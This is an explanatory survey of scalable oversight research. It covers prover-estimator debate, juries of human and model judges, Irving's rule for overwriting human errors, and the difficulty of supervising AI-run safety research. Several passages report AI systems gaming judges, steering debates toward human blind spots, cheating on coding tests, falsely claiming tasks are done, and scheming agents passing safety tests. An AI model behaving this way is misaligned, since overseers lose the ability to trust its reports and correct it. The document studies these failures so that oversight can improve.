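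6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the person's verdict, and in which direction.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. For example, suppose the estimator gives a 90% chance that a drug works, but its later probabilities for the sub-claims imply only 60%. A prover who said the 90% was too high gains 0.3 times that round's weight, and one who said it was too low loses the same amount. The weights grow each round, so the last round, where the person decides, has the largest.

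An honest estimator can reject the conclusion of the flawed 100-step argument without locating the flaw. It gives the main claim a probability of zero and each step a 99% chance of being true. These figures are consistent because one step is certain to be false, but each has only a 1% chance of being that step.

The prover has to pick a step and predict whether the estimator's 99% is too low or too high. If the prover always says "too low", 99 times out of 100 the step is true and the prover gains 0.01. The other time, the step is false and the prover loses 0.99. The average gain is zero, and always saying "too high" does no better. To gain on average, the prover would have to know more about the flaw's location than the estimator does. Ignorance of the flaw's location therefore helps the honest estimator, whereas it helps the dishonest side in an ordinary debate.

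For more complicated arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that suitable probabilities exist. The proof starts with an estimator that treats all combinations as equally likely, and adjusts its estimates whenever the prover could, on average, distinguish them from the truth. After a limited number of adjustments, the prover no longer can. Nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a reasonably small estimator could produce suitable probabilities, but it would have to be found through training.

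The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. With 100 sub-claims in one round, that factor alone has 91 digits, so the prover would have to present the steps in small groups over several rounds.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem's guarantees depend on several conditions:

- **A usable breakdown.** Repeated splitting must lead to claims that a person judges correctly, and the rule must give the right answer whenever the answers to the sub-claims are right.
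- **A prover who knows the answers.** An honest prover must be able to answer correctly every sub-claim that could come up in its argument.
- **A well-matched estimator.** The estimator needs access to the prover's knowledge and somewhat more computing power. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving accepted that a much stronger prover could steer the argument in ways the estimator couldn't counter.
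- **Training in the right order.** The estimator must have time to adapt to the prover's current strategy before the prover changes it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates to the estimator for each update to the prover.
- **Stability.** Small doubts about the sub-claims must add up to only a small doubt about the main claim.

To state stability formally, let z be the list of correct answers to the sub-claims, and M(z) the verdict that the rule gives for them. Let z′ be a random list in which each answer differs from the correct one with probability at most ε. The errors may be linked in any way. The breakdown is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0 and every such z′,

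P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε.

This must hold at every point that the honest prover's debate could reach. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

| Rule and correct answers | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|
| All 100 steps must be true, and they are | 100 |
| Most of 99 studies must support the claim, and 50 do | 50 |
| Most studies must support the claim, and two-thirds do | about 4 |

In the first row, making one randomly chosen step false gives each step a 1% chance of being wrong but always overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 100. Overturning a two-thirds majority requires discrediting a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones. Each supporting study then has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is about 4.

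Without stability, an honest prover can lose. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but a dishonest estimator gives the main claim a probability of zero and each step 99%, the same figures an honest estimator gave for the flawed argument. Each step's estimate is wrong by only 0.01, so the prover can win back very little by exposing the error. Sound and flawed arguments of this kind therefore both fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Without it, the debate may reject right answers, but lying still doesn't benefit a debater on average.

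The guarantee holds only if the conditions rarely fail. If the debate has d levels of sub-claims, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), a bound that shrinks quickly as d grows. With suitable training, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided that stability and the prover's knowledge each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of them. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 1%, this means accuracy above 95% if each condition fails on no more than about one question in 410,000. Training might still work if the conditions fail more often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

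### A simpler protocol, and a limit on all of them

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found that stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that computer scientists already used to study how many parts of a proof one must check. They used this result to design a simpler debate. The prover breaks the claim into sub-claims and answers each one. The opponent calculates ρ for those answers, and if ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation. The process repeats until a person judges the last claim.

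Suppose the prover falsely says that two-thirds of the studies support a claim, when most don't. At least a quarter of the studies the prover called supportive must then be unsupportive, so a random pick from that group finds one at least 25% of the time. If three such layers separate the original claim from the person's judgement, one debate catches the lie with probability at least 1/64. Running the debate 300 times catches it at least once with a probability of about 99%. With 99 studies at each layer, a full check would take about 970,000 judgements.

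The opponent doesn't need to know which answers are false or adapt to the prover's strategy. Honesty is each side's best policy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. But 300 human judgements are still a lot for one answer, and the number grows quickly with each additional layer.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can use a person's answers but not any knowledge of how the person reaches them. The number of judgements such a protocol needs must grow in proportion to ρ^d. For a fragile argument with 100 independent steps, a debate must therefore check a large share of them.

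### Tests so far

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published test of prover-estimator debate with human judges. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full test with language models. They trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one as prover and one as estimator, on questions about long texts. Larger models, including GPT-5 mini, replaced the human judge. The training failed to produce truthful reasoning, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

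Guan and Hou argue that the failure wasn't just due to the models being small, and that a good strategy can exist even if ordinary training can't find it. That is a reasonable worry, since the theorem doesn't show how to find the estimator. But their experiment provides little evidence about larger models. Before training, their estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They also trained it to match the judge's verdicts on the sub-claims instead of using the protocol's own rewards. In a real application, nobody would have correct verdicts on all the sub-claims.

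A better test would need problems for which researchers know where the flaw is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) notes that oversight experiments mostly record whether judges reach the right verdict, and rarely whether they find the actual mistake. When only the verdict counts, a judge who rejects a wrong program because a critic invented a bug is scored as correct. The paper provides solutions to hard problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. Barnes would also like experiments to use well-trained judges and to aim for very high reliability rather than a small but statistically significant gain over a baseline.

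### Are useful arguments stable?

Barnes was impressed by the 2025 theorem but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. The original problem was telling long, honest arguments from long, dishonest ones, and prover-estimator debate rejects both. An argument that depends on every step, such as a mathematical proof, is unstable by definition.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check formal proofs, while debate could handle claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in medicine or law. They argue that people should distrust a long chain of imprecise judgements anyway if one mistake could break it. This is persuasive for a chain of guesses, but less so for careful reasoning that nobody can fully formalise. For example, a safety argument might need to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that the test would have detected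 it, and that the model wasn't hiding it. More evidence can make each part more robust, but the conclusion still needs all three.

Barnes accepts that the physics debaters might have found more stable arguments if they had looked for independent lines of evidence. But AI systems may also reach correct conclusions for which no such argument exists. Long experience often makes experts rightly 90% sure of something they can't justify in steps a layperson could check.

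Stable arguments can also be wrong for reasons that the formal condition doesn't cover. In Li's example, the judge accepts a claim if most published studies support it. The definition of stability allows for linked errors in the answers about those studies, but not for the possibility that most of the studies are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about correlated evidence therefore still applies, because if the studies share a mistake that no sub-claim mentions, correct answers to every sub-claim can lead to a false conclusion.

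Barnes would prefer a protocol that could recognise when debaters could find a flaw if one existed. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who insists that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and deny that any range contains one. The opponent knows that at least one denial is false but can't say which without factoring the number. The proof that the test works may also be long, but mathematicians can quickly tell whether a proposed step in it is correct. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is therefore good evidence that it is sound, whereas failing to find a factor is poor evidence that the number is prime. The difficulty is convincing a judge who knows no mathematics that the two cases differ.

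Like the debate in UK AISI's safety case sketch, all these protocols also inherit any systematic error in the human judgements at the end.

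## Pooling judges and designing protocols that tolerate human error

Most scalable oversight protocols assume that one person can judge each small question correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this for AI safety research. For instance, a judge might have to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a different AI agent is scheming, and experts could well disagree. An obvious response is to ask several people and take the majority view.

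Suppose five judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The majority therefore does better than any single judge. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding more judges lowers its accuracy further.

Judges who beat chance on average can still do much worse than chance on particular questions. In the detective-story experiment of Liu and colleagues, 72% of judges named the culprit in the easiest story and 29% in the hardest. A majority vote of five such judges, each voting independently, would have been right about 86% of the time on the easiest story and 15% on the hardest. Average accuracy over the four stories would still have risen from about 55% to 58%, hiding the drop on the hardest story.

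### Votes that go wrong together

If some questions mislead most people, judges' errors are correlated, and a jury is less accurate than its size suggests. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses the beta-binomial, a standard model of this correlation. Each question has a probability q that a judge will get it right, and given q, the judges vote independently. Across questions, q follows a beta distribution with parameters α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where p is a judge's average accuracy and s = 1/ρ − 1. The correlation ρ is 0 if judges err independently and 1 if they always err together.

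For judges who are right 60% of the time, the model gives these results:

| Correlation ρ | Majority of five judges | Majority of an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 63.8% | 67.2% |
| 0.5 | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |

When the correlation between judges is only 0.2, an unlimited number of them does slightly worse than five independent judges. A common rule of thumb gives a similar answer by treating n judges with correlation ρ as equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. That number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five when ρ is 0.2.

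Most recent measurements of pooling come from juries of language models, whose errors are strongly correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth only about two independent votes. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 16 small models the correct answers and had them judge solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three improved on this by only 0.06 percentage points. Three judges of about that accuracy with independent errors would have reached roughly 97%.

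Using copies of one model helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a small version of Qwen chose the better of two answers 46.3% of the time. Juries of three and five copies scored 47.5% and 48.2%. Voting lowers the accuracy of independent judges who are worse than chance, so a jury of five independent judges of that quality would have scored about 43%. Correlation between the copies therefore also prevented this drop.

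People differ from one another more than copies of a model do, but they also share many errors. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note that irrelevant alternatives can shift people's preferences between two options, and that anchoring skews their numerical estimates. They add that the same distortions affect the feedback AI developers collect, but that developers rarely apply this research to it.

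Some shared errors are easy to remove once researchers know about them. The small Qwen model changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped, and a newer, stronger model still changed 14.7%. Showing the answers in random order stops this bias from consistently favouring either one. Voting can't do that, because judges who share a preference for the first answer will tend to vote the same way.

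### Juries against judge hacking

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata proposed juries as a defence against judge hacking in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the three argue on theoretical grounds that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries of varied judges may reduce this risk. They also warn that a majority vote can't correct a bias that most judges share.

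Variety among judges might help. Suppose each of five judges has a blind spot covering 10% of topics, on which a skilled debater can always win with a wrong answer. If all five share the same blind spot, the debater can fool the jury on 10% of topics. If the blind spots are independent, the debater can fool a majority on only about 0.9% of topics.

However, a debater trained to win will look for those topics. In the earlier example of training for approval, wrong answers still took over when the overseer's blind spot was smaller, only later. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore consider worst-case robustness crucial, meaning that a jury must stay accurate on every claim a dishonest debater could steer it towards. Carro and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because their debaters argued for fixed statements and couldn't search for the jury's weak points.

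There is some evidence that different judges share weak points. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model trained against one model judge learned to give wrong answers that also convinced judges from other model families. A strict panel of three judges still accepted 55% of these answers. This seems to be worse news for juries than the measurements of average accuracy, because the model fooled the panel after training against only one judge. But the training resembled consultancy, and an opponent might have exposed some of the errors.

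*More Convincing, Not More Correct* recommends that a judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review. Recchia's experiment suggested that this only works on problems the judge has some chance of solving.

A jury also needs a way to cope with an occasional bad judge. *RoPoLL*, a paper on juries of language models, shows that a single corrupted judge can distort a plain average by an unlimited amount. More robust ways of combining scores, of which the median is the simplest, can tolerate corruption in up to half of the jury. If five judges give an answer 7, 7, 8, 8 and 1, the average is 6.2 but the median is 7. A majority vote on a yes-or-no question already has similar protection. None of these methods helps when most of the judges make the same mistake.

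A jury of people and AIs might be more varied than a jury of people alone. People can still contribute if they make different mistakes from the AI, even though Shi and colleagues call the human at the end of the oversight process "the weak link". The evidence for mixed juries is weak so far. In a study by Carro and colleagues, talking to two AI models about a debate did not help people significantly more than talking to other people about it.

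### AISI's questions about raters

AISI has published a list of research questions on systematic human error. AISI treats this error partly as a design problem of how to collect and combine people's flawed ratings so that the model still learns to do good work, and compares this to representative democracy.

A protocol that pools judges could give confident ratings more weight. If the judges are independent and their accuracy is known, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the three is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. With these weights, the best judge outweighs the other two together, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time.

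Developers usually know judges' stated confidence but not their accuracy. If votes were weighted by stated confidence, a judge who claims 99% confidence but is right 81% of the time, like the pooled participants in Bowman's experiment, would get about three times the proper weight. AISI suggests giving less weight either to a rater's less confident choices or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The second method needs practice questions with known answers. Confidence weighting did slightly better than ordinary voting among Carro's human judges, but even well-calibrated judges can become confidently wrong when a model has learned to mislead them.

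AISI also asks whether raters should discuss their ratings first. Some psychological research suggests that discussion can greatly improve a group's accuracy, though it had no clear benefit in Carro's experiment. Discussion can also lead people or models to give in to the majority. In Carro's panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%.

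Being right did little to stop minority judges from changing their answers. Those told to hold the true general belief gave up a right answer 26% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to the right answer only 18% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, the figures were 11% and 28%, so discussion there did more good than harm. Nobody has yet compared varied and similar groups of people in this way. Until someone does, collecting votes before discussion is safer, because developers can then see what discussion changed.

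More time to reflect might improve each judgement but reduces how many a rater can make. A rater can make 20 judgements an hour at three minutes each, but only three at 20 minutes each. If errors are mostly random, 20 hasty judgements may train a model better than three careful ones. If errors are systematic, more time is the better choice only if it reduces them, which it didn't in Recchia's experiment. AISI notes that people should ideally decide quickly on very easy and very hard questions, since further thought changes little, and asks whether raters of AI work do this.

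It is unclear whether raters judge better when they can question the model. Cross-examination caught some of the errors in Recchia's preliminary experiment, but asking questions made no difference in Khan's debates. AISI wants to know which questions work best and whether people tend to choose the most informative ones. It also asks whether an AI's answers contain signs of trustworthiness that a non-expert could recognise, as people sometimes judge a human expert by tone or crispness. A model can learn to imitate tone and crispness, so AISI suggests using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for other signs.

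People who audit AI agents may spend most of their time looking at harmless actions, which makes it hard to stay alert for a rare dangerous one. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, an auditor who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. AISI wants studies with human participants on auditing, cross-examination, prover-estimator debate and how much small changes affect a protocol's result.

Pooling can address only part of what limits human supervision. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, identify five bottlenecks:

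- biased judgement that depends on context
- plural and contested values
- limited attention and throughput
- limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise
- limited expertise for checking the work

More raters can supply more judgements and average out individual quirks. They can't make up for expertise that none of them has.

### Letting the sceptic overwrite some answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a May 2025 post, Geoffrey Irving instead assumed that some systematic errors would remain and asked whether a debate could still reach safe conclusions.

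Irving models the human as an oracle, a device that a procedure can query but not inspect. The oracle is a function H : X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. Its output is a distribution because people don't always answer the same question the same way.

As in AISI's safety case sketch, debate is a shortcut for a much longer procedure that would consult H at the end of every branch of an argument. Suppose developers have a procedure N that would be safe if H made no errors, or only random ones. They want to use it with people who make systematic errors. Irving's assumption is that these errors are rare, though nobody knows where they are. If developers draw a question x from a distribution μ, then

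P[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε.

Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Irving adds the following rules:

1. Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks some questions for rejection. R(x) = 1 means that Bob rejects the human's answer to question x.
2. The classifier may reject at most a fraction ε of questions, measured by μ.
3. Whenever the debate consults the human about a rejected question, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes.

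With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions, all equally likely, and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. Alice claims that most of 99 studies support a treatment, and the human judges each study. Only 45 support it, but the human mistakenly counts another eight, for a total of 53. An honest Bob overwrites those eight answers, which brings the total back to 45, and Alice correctly loses.

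Bob can also overwrite right answers. If 66 studies really support the treatment, he would need to change 17 answers to destroy the majority. He can change only ten, so Alice wins. But if 52 support it, Bob can defeat a true claim by changing three answers. An argument in which every step must hold is even easier to defeat, because Bob needs to overwrite only one answer.

The rule is therefore biased towards rejection. As long as people's errors stay within the limit, a false claim can't win by relying on them, because an honest Bob can correct them all. True claims also fail, though, when the evidence for them is thin. Prover-estimator debate has a similar weakness with unstable arguments, but its stability condition concerns small doubts about sub-claims, while Irving's rule deals with mistakes by the human judge.

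### Ordinary questions and debaters' questions

The choice of μ makes a large difference. Irving considers using either a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution, which consists of the questions that trained debaters end up asking people.

Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions. Trained debaters may learn which questions those are and steer their debates toward them. If 80% of the questions they send to people fall within that 1%, people will be wrong at least 80% of the time. They may do worse, because the other 20% could include strange questions that rarely come up. Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough to make a debate safe.

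Bob's power to overwrite can solve this if his limit is a share of ordinary questions. He can then reject the entire 1% that people get wrong, which makes up 80% of what the debaters ask. If his limit is instead a share of the debaters' questions, he can reject only 1% of those. People would still be wrong on at least 79% of them, and a dishonest Alice could rely on their errors.

But developers may not know the natural distribution. To apply the limit, they would have to say how likely every possible question is, including questions about new research that nobody has asked yet. They do know the induced distribution, because they can record what trained debaters ask. In this example, however, errors are not rare in that distribution, and further training could change it again.

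Measuring by ordinary questions also gives a dishonest Bob a lot of freedom. Rejecting a question that almost never comes up in ordinary life uses almost none of his allowance, so he could overwrite the answers to nearly all unusual questions. Alice would then have to build her argument from familiar ones. That may be possible for a medical claim based on many published studies, but much harder for a new result in AI safety research.

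### Wei Dai's objection

In a comment on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε. Irving wanted an assumption that experiments could verify. Dai replied that, for many of the questions people would have to judge, there are no right answers to compare their judgments with.

Even with an answer key, researchers checking the assumption would need about 300 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because people who are wrong on 1% of questions have about a 5% chance of answering 300 random questions without a mistake. The questions would also have to come from the right distribution.

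Irving offered two partial answers:

- **Spend more on a sample of questions.** Developers could give some of the questions to teams with more expertise and more time, and compare their answers with those of ordinary judges. If developers also know μ, which Irving concedes is hard, this gives some idea of ε.
- **Choose ε by what works.** Developers could raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work in some area, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving wrote that this "isn't amazing" but expected developers to need it for many safety settings that reduce a system's usefulness.

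The first answer can catch errors that come from haste or ignorance, but not errors the expert teams share. If ordinary judges are wrong on 3% of questions and the teams make the same mistakes on a third of those, the measured error rate in the comparison will be 2%. A developer who set ε at 2% would give Bob too little power to correct the judges.

Under the second answer, developers choose the most protection that still allows useful work, which may be less than they need. Suppose people are wrong on 5% of questions, but useful work stops once ε exceeds 2%. The developers would settle just below 2% and lose the guarantee, and they couldn't tell from the procedure that they had lost it. This might still be better than no protection, since Bob could correct some of the errors.

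Dai also doubted that many claims have arguments robust enough to survive. In his example, he replaced the human with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always knows whether a program will eventually stop. Alice claims that a certain program stops, and μ makes all programs equally likely. The programs relevant to her claim are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overwrite every useful answer and stay within his limit. Alice then wins only if she can prove the claim without the oracle.

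The same thing happens in the example of the 99 studies if the number of possible questions grows. With 1,000 questions and an ε of 1%, Bob can overwrite ten answers. With 10,000, he can overwrite 100, more than the number of studies, so Alice loses even if every study supports her. A narrower μ that covers only medical studies would help Alice, but developers would then have to show that people rarely make errors within that set. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply dealt only with how to choose ε.

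### Debaters with limited computation

Irving's result assumes that Bob can find every question on which people are wrong. A real Bob couldn't examine every possible question or write out a complete list of the ones to reject. Irving suggests using a copy of Bob as the list, much as cross-examination uses a saved copy of a debater:

1. At the start, the developers save a copy of Bob, whom Irving calls Cliff.
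2. They show Cliff random questions from μ and check that he doesn't reject more than a fraction ε of them.
3. Alice and Bob hold their debate. When it reaches a question for the human, the developers ask Cliff whether to reject it.
4. If Cliff rejects the question, Bob supplies the answer.
5. The developers restore Cliff to his saved state after every question, so he can't adapt his rejections to the course of the debate.

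Alice and Bob can both predict what Cliff will do, because they have everything he knew at the start. But Cliff has to decide what he would reject before the argument unfolds, which may take a lot of thinking. Irving considered building up Cliff's decisions gradually as the debate moves from a claim to its sub-claims. He did not know how to do this, because the human can face overlapping questions in different branches, so the developers can't simply divide the rejections among the branches.

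A limited Bob can also reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. He might be able to describe "questions where the longer answer is wrong", but perhaps not a thousand unrelated questions that happen to mislead people. If people's errors are predictable and easy to describe, as Yudkowsky claims, that would help Bob, although it is a problem for ordinary training on human ratings. Bob would still have to recognise which answers were wrong, and he might be unable to reject questions where people's errors follow no pattern.

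Irving thought something useful could probably still be proved for limited debaters, but he wasn't confident. He hoped to find out whether his approach could be combined with the work that became prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues' protocol already works when the opponent can't find the flawed answers, but not when the human misjudges the last claim.

Both approaches treat the human as a black box. Li and colleagues leave open whether protocols could do better by using some knowledge of how people reach their answers. In a comment on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley similarly called for a more complex theory of human error. People make more mistakes when tired, rushed or stressed, and these may be mostly random, while manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. A single ε doesn't distinguish between these kinds of error. With a better theory, developers might be able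 to let Bob overwrite more answers on the questions where people are easiest to manipulate, and fewer elsewhere.

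## Judgements with no answer to check against

Wei Dai's complaint that many questions have no right answers to compare people's judgements with applies to more than the choice of ε. The experiments all used an answer key to measure accuracy. Without one, it is not obvious what leading an overseer toward the truth means, and the answer depends on why the key is missing.

Sometimes the answer is missing only because nobody has paid for it. A laboratory could measure the vitamin C in a batch of strawberries, and a team of fact-checkers could spend a day on one sentence. Developers can buy answers like these for a sample of verdicts, as Irving proposed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest also using research problems that scientists solved after a model's training data ends, because the results are known but the model wasn't trained on them.

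Judgements about evidence are harder. An overseer may have to say whether a model is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective. The question has an answer, but the overseer has to judge before anyone knows it. The best an overseer can do is give a probability that fits the evidence. Nobody can check a single probability, because a model with only a 5% chance of scheming may turn out to scheme. A long series is easier to check, since about 95% of the things an overseer calls 95% likely should turn out to be true. But a company that approves one new model every few months won't have a long series, and it might learn of a mistake only from the damage it causes.

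On questions of value, people disagree about whether there is any fact to find.

### What people would want after reflection

Irving and Askell set aside the dispute over whether an objective standard of good exists, because no such standard is yet available as a target for training. They define the right answer as the one a person would give if they knew their own biases, had access to all the world's knowledge and had thought for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium.

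"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday, in which one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. In another version, the objection is that Bali is too hot, and the reply is that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The first reply concerns a fact and the second a taste, but both bring the traveller closer to the choice they would make with full information, which is what good help on a question of value does. An assistant that showed pictures of empty beaches and left out the rainy season might take them further from that choice.

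Irving and Askell concede that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy combination of brain processes in which reasoning plays a limited part. A person might settle on different answers depending on the order in which they hear the arguments. If both answers would survive further thought, there is no single answer to lead that person toward. Researchers could test for this by varying the order of the arguments, or by checking whether people change back after hearing the other side. Such tests would expose some manipulation, but they would miss a prejudice that no argument changes.

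People will also continue to disagree. Irving and Askell count an AI as aligned if it recognises such a disagreement and either picks an action that is reasonable whoever is right or leaves the matter to further human deliberation. They accept that some decisions can't wait, such as which way to swerve when a car's brakes fail, but they believe that doing nothing is usually a safe fallback for long-term safety. For a company deciding whether to release a model, that means not releasing it. But this fallback only helps overseers who notice that the question is still open, and an assistant that makes them confident in an answer removes their reason to wait.

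### Why safety research is hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on judgements about evidence. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. At each stage, people and copies of the current agent, Agent N, study its successor, Agent N+1, and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company puts Agent N+1 to work, including on the assessment of Agent N+2. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent isn't scheming, since their warning doesn't depend on sabotage.

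The first premise is that safety research contains many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. A fuzzy task has no clear criterion of success, unlike a crisp task such as proving a theorem. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they couldn't write down a rule for it. Safety research has many hard fuzzy tasks because developers can't put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the model they care about.

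Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science as evidence that such judgement is flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium they thought carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. The example also shows that such mistakes can be corrected, because physicists could keep testing their ideas until they found the error. But a company that wrongly approves a dangerous agent may not get a second attempt.

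The second premise is that training puts AI-written research under stronger pressure to win approval than human research. Human researchers want approval too, but training adjusts an agent directly toward whatever reviewers reward. The third premise, which follows from the second, is that the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers miss them, like the wrong answers that always passed in the earlier example. The experiments on judge hacking support this for story questions, programs and mathematics, but not yet for whole research projects.

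Bowkis and colleagues also cite failures in models from April 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents sometimes make failed work look successful. They are weaker evidence about undetected errors, because the developers caught these failures.

Other errors may get through because they don't look like human ones. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. Agents can also write more than reviewers have time to read carefully. And if agents start to design the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect every later project that relies on it.

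### Ten papers that share an assumption

The last premise is that people easily over-count evidence, even when every piece of it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. An example with invented numbers shows how much over-counting can matter.

Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper reports a different test, and the agent passes them all. An honest agent always passes, while a scheming agent passes half the time if the theory is right and every time if it is wrong. Each paper gives a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, so a scheming agent passes any one test with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55.

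The theory is either right in every paper or wrong in every paper, so the chance that a scheming agent passes n tests is 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1. An overseer who treats the papers as independent will wrongly put it at 0.55ⁿ.

| Papers | Probability of scheming, treating papers as independent | Correct probability of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
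| 20 | 0.0002% | 2.4% |

After ten papers, the overseer underestimates the risk by a factor of almost 40, even though each paper's own stated uncertainty was correct. More papers of the same kind make the overseer more confident but barely change the real risk, because they can't reduce the doubt about the theory. If the agent passed a single test that didn't depend on the theory, and that a scheming agent would pass half the time, the risk would halve to about 1.2%.

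An overseer who knew about the shared theory could do this calculation, but Bowkis and colleagues worry more about links that nobody knows about. The agents that wrote the papers may share training data, and the reviewers may share biases. A link can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but the overseer would then have to trust whoever selected them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a few new studies that condense a large body of research. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would be the score. The method makes review easier because people can read the few new studies closely, but a study that predicts the conclusions of ten flawed papers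 may repeat their shared mistake.

### Replies from people who expect AI research help to work

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*. Leike agrees that fuzzy tasks are a problem and reports little progress on the hard ones despite much work in 2025, but doesn't think automated research has to wait for a solution. Researchers can already measure a good deal of alignment work, for instance with automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the result. Developers also need only an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to continue from there, so they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. People could still read and understand this AI's work, because it would be in their own field.

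In a comment collected under *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the Bowkis paper, objects that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. The work also involves fuzzy choices throughout, down to what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can isolate them to check them.

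Leike replied that people would go on evaluating the important results for some time, and could adjust the agents' instructions to work around shared errors. Leike also thinks most of the small choices don't matter much. This is reasonable if people can tell which results are important and what is wrong with them, but Bowkis and Pfau doubt that they can. Leike also suggested having models replicate the most interesting findings many times, which protects against lucky results but not against a mistake that every copy makes.

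The best evidence on Leike's side comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. For all ten kinds, the method with the highest benchmark score also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

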